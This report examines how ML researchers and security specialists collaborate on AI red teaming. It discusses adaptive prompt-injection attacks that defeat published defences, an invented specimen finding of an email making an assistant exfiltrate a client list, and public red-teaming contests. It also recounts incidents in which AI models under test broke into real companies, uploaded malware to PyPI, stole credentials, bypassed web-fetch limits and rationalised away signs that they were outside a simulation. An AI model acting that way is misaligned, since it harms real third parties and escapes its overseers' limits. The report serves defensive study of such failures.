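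Microsoft sells these products and chose which cases to publish. The paper doesn't estimate how many serious flaws the team missed, so it is better evidence of the variety of failures than of the team's success rate.

Brunner and colleagues suggest a different mix of testers for each kind of target:

| Target | Who tests it |
| --- | --- |
| A model that customers reach through a programming interface | A cyber red team may be enough |
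| A model still in development | A cyber red team tests the computers and suppliers, ML red-teamers join the research, and testers try individual attacks on the model |
| A product with a model inside | All of them |

The email assistant belongs in the last row. The first row seems too optimistic for a chatbot that might give dangerous advice, because a cyber red team may not look for such advice.

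The timing of a red-team exercise matters as much as its scope. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 11 participants described red teaming that began only after the software was complete, and four described tests just before release. Attacking a finished product is a more realistic test, but changing the product at that stage is expensive. The company could run a one-day test on the design and a longer one on the finished assistant.

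A scope that contains only things nobody minds testing is a sign of trouble. Ren and colleagues interviewed an expert who received a government list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether a chatbot would repeat them. Such a test may satisfy a regulator, but it won't find harmful responses written in ordinary words.

### Dividing the work between people and software

ML researchers often expect a program to find the best attacks, while security specialists expect a person to. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) attributes this difference to the history of the two fields. In computer security, people use many tools but mostly devise new attacks themselves. In research on image classifiers, a program that needed little compute could fool a classifier far more reliably than a person could. Many of the researchers who did that work expected the same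 with language models, but the programs turned out to be slow and compute-intensive, and skilled people often did better.

Software is still useful for repetitive work. Microsoft's red team built a free tool, PyRIT, that writes variations of a prompt, sends them to a model and scores the answers. Sending the same prompt many times also shows how often it causes a failure. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity.

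Many testers don't trust such tools. Ren and colleagues report that 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the tools they had, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their work. The tools have probably improved since that paper appeared in November 2025. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) recommends automating one part of a manual exercise at a time, such as gathering information about the target, and connecting the parts later. Google sells AI models and benefits if red teams use more of them, but gradual automation also lets a team compare each automated part with what people can do.

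A company can also pay for a large number of human testers. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prize money. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest Gray Swan opened in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, though that assessment isn't independent because Reflection AI was a sponsor.

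Contests attract people a company would not otherwise hire. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. But its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The relaunched site therefore offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Gray Swan recruits testers for its paid work from the same community, so it benefits from training them.

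The attacks take place in simulated environments, and a person has to direct each AI agent. Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. A company that automates its own tests should adopt a similar rule, since a testing agent could also attack the wrong system.

For the email assistant, software could send thousands of variations and repeat the successful ones, while people look for new kinds of attack and read every success. Too much automation may produce 300 "successes" that are all the same email in different words, or that nobody has read. If people do everything by hand, they may find a leak but not know whether it happens once in two attempts or once in 2,000.

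### How a low success rate can mislead

The easiest way to test a defence is to try a fixed list of known attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), for example, describes a Gray Swan contest whose organisers added participants' attacks to open benchmarks. But developers can see such a list too, and may build a defence that stops those attacks and few others.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these two, but a program that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers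 also held a contest in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against one of these two defences and 178 against the other.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the strongest defences against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones. That figure is not an average, because it comes from the most successful attack on 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an AI agent that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that let nothing through, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it.

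Even that result has limits. If the attacks were independent and one in 5,000 could get past the filter, the chance of seeing no leak in 15,000 would be

(1 − 1/5,000)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

So the true rate is probably lower than one in 5,000 for this attacker, but a different attacker might think of something the agent never tried. The filter also had to protect particular secrets the researchers had planted, which software can probably recognise more easily than a client list the model has summarised in its own words.

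Adaptive tests can make a defence look less useful than it is. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much it would cost. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that security in practice aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. A defence that fails after a week of expert work may be good enough for a restaurant's booking assistant but useless for a bank. Readers can judge this only if the report states how much effort the attack took.

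### What to record with a success rate

One of Gray Swan's earlier contests shows what a useful record contains. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model do something harmful without revealing this to the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

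The overall success rate depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants made 271,588 attempts and could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent of attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions. If a report gave only "the success rate", readers couldn't tell which figure it was, and the two differ by a factor of four.

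The attackers could see the conversation in which their text would appear and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to attacks of this kind. That seems too strong, because the success rate is an average over participants of very different skill, and one expert with a month to spare might do much better. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

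Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are clients of Gray Swan, and employees of several developers with models in the contest co-wrote the paper. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and British and American government institutes received the full data. Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks, which limits what criminals can learn but also what other researchers can check.

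A joint team should record at least four facts with every success rate:

| Fact | Why an ML researcher needs it | Why a security specialist needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's budget in hours, money and access | To repeat the test under the same conditions | To judge which real attackers could afford the attack |
| The number of attempts, including failures | To calculate the rate and its uncertainty | To decide how soon to block a sender |
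| Whether the attacker adapted to the defence | To know whether the defence works on new attacks | To know whether it would stop a persistent attacker |
| The damage reached | To choose which failures to work on first | To decide whether to delay the release |

### A specimen finding

Microsoft's red team describes each failure by the system, the actor, the steps, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user, so the format also works for accidents. The example below adds the four facts above and the people who must act. Its company, test and figures are invented.

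| Finding 7 | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out the client list |
| --- | --- |
| System | Email assistant, March version, with its filters and ten test mailboxes |
| Actor | An outsider who can send email but can't log in |
| Steps | The email enters the mailbox, the model reads it, and the assistant sends a file. The exact text is in a restricted folder. |
| Weakness | The model obeys instructions in material it reads, and the assistant can send files without approval |
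| Damage reached | All 1,200 records in a fake client list arrived at an outside address that the testers control |
| Budget | Two testers for three days (48 hours) and $300 of computing, with no access to the model's internals |
| Fixed attacks | 0 of 400 succeeded |
| Adaptive attacks | 4 of 300 succeeded, the first on attempt 163. The testers knew how the filter worked and changed their emails after each failure. |
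| Repeats | The most effective email succeeded in 18 of 40 new attempts (45 per cent; plausible range 30 to 60) |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, and whether employees would notice |
| Disagreement | The ML researchers expect that more training would lower the rate. The security specialists want to remove the permission to send files. |
| Decision | The product manager will remove the permission by 21 March and decide by 30 April whether to restore it |
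| Reported | To the company and the model's supplier on 11 March |
| Retest | 28 March: the same email 40 times, then two days of new attacks by someone who knows about the repair |

The table lists the repeats in a separate row because the testers chose that email after it had already worked. Counting the attempt that first showed it worked would have made the rate look too high. The fixed attacks also have their own row because a company that had tried only those would have reported a perfect result.

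At a 45 per cent success rate, an attacker who sent the email to three employees would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting the list, if the attempts were independent. An ML researcher can use the same row to check whether a new version of the model has improved. With only 40 repeats, though, a fall from 45 to 35 per cent could easily be chance.

### Who must act on the results

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and money to fix them. The danger of using separate teams is that nobody makes the repairs. Brunner and colleagues advise naming the teams responsible for repairs at the start. In some of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, the same people found flaws and proposed or made the repairs. That saves time and suits a small company, but testers who must fix whatever they find have a reason to find fewer flaws.

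Ren and colleagues found that red teams often had less power than the blue teams, which defend the systems. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another participant had helped break into the system behind a weather-forecasting product and pause its sensors. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

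All 17 participants worked in China, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Most were testers or researchers, so a study of blue teams might reach different conclusions. The interviews can't show how common such pressure is, but they do show that an exercise can fail for reasons that have little to do with how ML researchers and security specialists think.

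Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make. It would also help to decide before the exercise who can delay the release, and to choose someone who won't lose a bonus for delaying it. If that person decides not to fix a flaw, they should record why. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not fix everything, but say that red teaming becomes a performance unless someone tracks the findings and checks the fixes.

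How the red team presents its results can make the blue team more willing to use them. Google's red-teamers keep a detailed log of everything they do in an exercise. The log protects them if something goes wrong and helps the blue team tell the test from a real attack. Afterwards, the two teams compare the log with what the blue team noticed, so the blue team learns which of its alarms worked as well as which failed. Google also shares results as stories of how an attack unfolded. A story may persuade a manager who would ignore a percentage, but it can make a rare failure sound common, so it should include the attack's success rate.

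The clearest warning signs are a manager stopping a test because it is succeeding, and someone closing a finding without a retest or after retesting with only the original email. When Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 language models for release, testers and developers went through several rounds of attack and repair. The company building the email assistant should reserve time and money for at least a second round before it sets a release date.

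## Where collaboration on AI red teaming has failed

Between 2023 and 2026, four joint efforts to test AI systems publicly ran into trouble. The problems ranged from contest results that developers found hard to use, to AI models breaking into real companies during tests. Much of what the parties wanted, withheld and said afterwards is on record, so these cases can help show whether differences between machine learning researchers and security specialists cause such failures.

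### The contests at DEF CON

In August 2023 at DEF CON, 2,244 people attacked models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions, without knowing whose model they were attacking. They held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. The developers hoped to learn about failures their own staff had missed, and the White House, which backed the event, wanted to show that outsiders could find them.

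The results came out slowly. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), published about two weeks after the event, said that the organisers would give the companies the data and publish a full report later. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the contest, published its report in April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. By then Anthropic and Google had both released new generations of models. Developers could learn from the report which kinds of prompt had worked, but they would have to test again to find out whether those prompts still worked.

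The contest's organisers found that asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked as an attack, which is awkward for developers because ordinary users make the same requests. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), Humane Intelligence's researchers thought public red teaming could reveal shortcomings but could not replace other safeguards. They also noted that the contest had covered only text.

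Neither community could easily treat the red-teaming conversations as findings. ML researchers couldn't calculate a reliable failure rate from them because participants chose their own targets and gave up when they liked. Security specialists would want to know what a model was supposed to do before calling a bad answer a flaw, and developers had mostly not specified this.

The 2024 contest tried to deal with both problems. AI Village, the group behind DEF CON's AI events, had 495 people test a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants evaluated the model and a panel from OLMo's safety programme decided whether its documentation needed to change. The panel paid cash for successful reports. But Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, concluded that the public couldn't properly red-team a model while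 developers documented its purpose so poorly. His criticism carries some weight because an organiser has more reason to call an event a success.

Another objection is that such contests use unpaid labour. If each participant in 2023 had one session, together they worked 1,870 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee, and were unpaid apart from a few prizes. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, ask whether companies are simply using the public as a resource.

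*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) defends public exercises because they let more people test AI systems. Most people who can do expert evaluations at scale work for the AI developers. In-house teams may lack diversity and may use the developer's own categories of harm instead of those that users would choose. Several contributors to the paper work for Humane Intelligence, which organises public exercises. Its contest with a Singapore government agency, for example, looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Public exercises can also help small companies that can't afford a red team.

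Organisers can keep the contests and answer the complaint about labour by paying for useful findings, as AI Village did in 2024. Most contestants would still earn nothing, but they would have less reason to feel used if developers told them which reports had led to a change. An agreement made before the 2023 contest could have required this feedback, a description of each model's purpose, and a date for the results.

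### The unpublished CAMLIS report

In September and October 2024, any adult living in the United States could enter an online contest that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST. Entrants tried to make a meal planner recommend harmful food, a travel adviser state falsehoods and a television guide reveal the ending of a series. These tasks stood in for more serious failures, with a plot twist, for example, representing private or dangerous information. Kennedy and colleagues count 457 entrants, but one entrant, in *Red Teaming 2*, puts the number at over 500.

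The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to Arlington, Virginia, for a second phase at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) on 24–26 October. Working in two teams, they attacked office software from four owners, including a program that generates video avatars. They also judged whether NIST's list of risks from generative AI was useful to a red team. The exercise was meant to inform the owners of flaws in their products and NIST of flaws in its list.

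The people involved seem to have got on well. *Red Teaming 2*, by an entrant with a humanities doctorate, found that ordinary language was often enough to get round a model's safeguards. It also describes the entrant collaborating with the other red-teamers and talking to officials from NIST, CISA and the White House and engineers from Microsoft and Meta.

The failure came only after the exercise. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same entrant writes that the participants' report documented their attacks but "was never published", and hints at a political reason by noting that this was January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. *Wired* reported on the study that August. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the teams had found 139 new ways to bypass safeguards.

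Some related material is public. In a NIST report (2025) on the wider pilot that included the online contest, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe tests of seven applications from five organisations. Annotators who judged whether an application had broken its rules answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Even with simple tasks such as avoiding spoilers, they couldn't decide in 15 per cent of these judgements. In a short paper, Kennedy and colleagues describe how the Arlington exercise worked, but they list none of the 139 attacks and call the government partner "undisclosed".

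The best evidence for a political reason comes from *Wired*'s sources, who said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. One of them added that publishing such papers had become very difficult even under President Biden, so the change of government may not be the only reason. NIST has not publicly explained the decision.

The report's subject may also have mattered. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its main AI risk framework. NIST later announced that its AI centre had helped analyse Gray Swan's contest on hijacking AI agents, so the agency could evidently publish red-teaming results about ordinary security. Political caution is therefore the most likely explanation, though no public document shows who stopped the report.

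The organisers could have protected the results by agreeing in advance that Humane Intelligence would publish them after 90 days if NIST did not. An official could still have objected, but only before 30 people did the work.

### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

In spring 2026, several models being tested by Irregular, an AI security company, broke into real companies instead of the simulated ones built for the tests. Irregular tests unreleased models for developers who want to know how much a model could help an attacker. It tries to give them realistic answers by building simulated companies and setting each model a "capture the flag" task, in which the model has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information.

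According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told its model, Claude, in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular had left Claude with access. In one scenario, Irregular had also given the fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online and attacked it. In four runs, it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

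In another scenario, Claude uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The program stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In yet another scenario, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

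The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that, in a separate case, its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by 24 July. At first it could reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed the attacks.

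Part of the reason is how Anthropic had been checking its tests. For most evaluations it had run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Such a sample can show how a model usually behaves, but only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later searched had ended in a real break-in. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a small chance of including even one of them:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

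Trying to open an outside website from the test machine before the first run would have revealed the open connection far more easily than reading a transcript.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why its staff missed the problem. They usually have 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Software that looks for suspicious activity helps little, because the models are supposed to attack. Staff normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real organisation, but they overlooked this one. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet.

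The two companies may have had different plans in mind. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. If so, Anthropic may have told Claude that the connection was closed while someone at Irregular thought it was normally open. A one-page description of the set-up, approved by both companies, would probably have exposed the difference.

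Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour. Claude had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and may have interpreted signs that it was on the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. For example, it took the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was fake.

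The rules that Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow combine both kinds of expertise:

- Close the internet connection by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- Check that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another.
- Tell the model what it must not do, for example "You should not access the internet", instead of only telling it that it has no access.
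- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

Closing the internet connection would not have prevented every incident that summer, because Claude also took unauthorised actions in a test where Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The instructions and the monitoring matter most in that kind of test.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.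 It told the affected agencies and briefed the White House.

Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The October cases make it harder to blame one supplier's mistake alone, because Anthropic's own tests and everyday use of Claude had produced similar behaviour. Outsiders can't judge the cases for themselves because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their flaws.

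### One issue, four announcements

Anthropic says it told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular says all the relevant developers heard about them in late July. Both accounts could be true, since Irregular could have warned its other customers within days of hearing from Anthropic. Irregular also says it had solved the problem before anyone announced it.

Anthropic published its account on 30 July, and Meta and OpenAI followed by the end of August. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its model, Gemini, had entered three companies' systems in May, which *The Wall Street Journal* had reported first. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public saw what looked like a string of separate breakouts, which would suggest a problem with the models. The shared cause was one badly configured test environment, which suggests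 a problem with a supplier.

The companies gave mostly similar explanations. OpenAI blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. In *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Kitson (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that Gemini had guessed passwords for websites it treated as part of the test. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped once it identified the companies as real.

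Anthropic reported three incidents in three different scenarios, although Irregular describes a single issue that came from the scenario with the unlucky name. All three incidents involved the open internet connection, but only one involved the name. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search by Anthropic found a fourth incident, also in an evaluation built by the same partner.

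Irregular says it delayed its account until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their procedures. This is understandable, since it depends on those customers, who compete with one another and would not want a supplier to discuss their unreleased models. But Irregular was probably the only party that could see the whole pattern from the beginning, so its delay meant the public had to wait for the slowest developer to comment before getting a complete explanation.

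The delay made it harder for other testing companies to learn from Irregular's mistake, though it did not leave Irregular's own tests open to further accidents if Irregular really had fixed the problem by 30 July. A clause in Irregular's contracts could have allowed it to publish a short technical warning within, say, two weeks, without naming customers or models. The clause could also have set one date for all the announcements, much as chip makers planned to do with Spectre.

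### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

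OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly which information was involved or what each person did with it.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing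 them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its own short-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may in good faith share something that a policy forbids, and a company may enforce a policy more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. As in the Cathedral dispute, an outsider would need the documents to decide, especially the policy, the messages to METR, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material.

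The collaboration offered OpenAI an independent explanation of a serious incident and METR a chance to study systems that outsiders rarely see. An evaluator can do this work only if employees speak to it frankly. The three researchers fear that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. If they are right, outside evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the firings.

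A written agreement could have listed what staff were free to tell METR, what needed approval, and who had to answer approval requests within a day or two. It could also have protected employees who followed it. OpenAI says its policies were clear, so such rules may have existed. If so, someone outside the management chain could have reviewed the alleged breach before the company fired anyone.

### How much culture explains

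The table gives a judgement of how well the public record supports each explanation. "Strong" means established facts or both sides' accounts support it, "some" means the evidence is partial, and "possible" means it fits the facts but has no direct evidence. A dash means nothing public points to it. The Irregular case has two rows because the break-ins and the staggered announcements were separate failures.

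| Failure | Misunderstanding between fields | Secrecy | Competition | Legal risk | Haste | Unequal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-to-use results from DEF CON | Some | Some | Possible | – | Some | Some |
| Unpublished CAMLIS report | – | Strong | – | – | – | Strong |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Some | – | – | – | Some | – |
| Separate announcements | – | Strong | Possible | Possible | – | Possible |
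| OpenAI dismissals | Possible | Strong | Possible | Possible | – | Strong |

One way to test the cultural explanation is to ask whether the failure would still have happened if everyone involved had known both machine learning and security well.

Organisers fluent in both fields would probably have asked each developer in DEF CON's 2023 contest to state what its model was for, and had participants repeat successful attacks so that researchers could estimate how often they worked. The 2024 contest was closer to this. But even fluent organisers could not have lengthened the 50-minute sessions or made a developer fix anything. The difference between the fields explains part of the result, and the organisers' lack of time and power explains much of the rest.

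CAMLIS is the clearest evidence against the cultural explanation. Participants from many backgrounds worked together and finished a report. Better mutual understanding would not have helped, because the decision to publish belonged to an agency they had no power over.

The break-ins are harder to classify as a failure of collaboration between the two fields. The lost information about internet access and the use of samples to look for a rare disaster are consistent with ML researchers trusting a sentence in a prompt and security specialists not foreseeing how a model would reason. But Irregular specialises in testing AI models, and Anthropic has its own security staff, so both companies already had people who knew both subjects. The misunderstanding they describe was between a customer and a supplier, and two security companies could have made the same mistake with a hired test network.

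Calling the problem a "misunderstanding" is also convenient for companies that want to keep working together, because neither has to take the blame. The known facts point at least as much to missing checks and short deadlines. Anthropic took only a day to find the incidents once it looked, which suggests that nobody had made the search a priority. The table lists only "some" for haste because nobody has shown that a longer deadline would have led to a better check.

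The announcements could have been spread over seven weeks even without a gap between machine learning and security. The developers knew what had happened, and each followed its own procedure. Their models had entered other people's computers without permission, so lawyers may well have wanted to review every sentence. Each developer also had reason to let a rival attract attention first. Neither motive appears in a public document, but Irregular has confirmed that it held back its own account for its customers' sake.

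OpenAI describes a breach of trust, while the researchers accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI could end the researchers' jobs, and they could only appeal to its committees and the public. Neither side blames a difference between fields, and nobody has said that security specialists made the decision, but a cultural explanation is possible. Researchers learn to exchange drafts and results with colleagues elsewhere, while people who protect a company's secrets expect everyone to ask before sharing. A message to METR could have seemed like ordinary cooperation to the sender and a leak to an investigator.

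Misunderstanding between the fields probably contributed to two of the five failures and may have contributed to the dismissals. Secrecy and unequal power are better supported explanations in the other cases. Five failures in four cases are too few to show how common each cause is, and the sample is biased because journalists write about firings and withheld reports, but not about collaborations that end when a researcher and a penetration tester stop answering each other's emails. Cultural problems may therefore be more common than these cases suggest.

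### Early warning signs

A manager can check for these signs before and during a joint test:

- **Nobody has promised a publication date,** or one party can stop publication without giving a reason.
- **The two sides have never compared their descriptions of the test set-up,** and nobody has checked the descriptions against the real machines.
- **Reviewers read only a sample of the logs,** although a single event could do serious harm.
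- **A tester works for several competitors** and has no agreed way to warn them all, or the public, about the same problem.
- **Staff don't know what they may tell an outside evaluator,** or they begin to ask for permission to say things they used to say freely.
- **The organisers can say how many people took part** but can't name anything a developer changed as a result.
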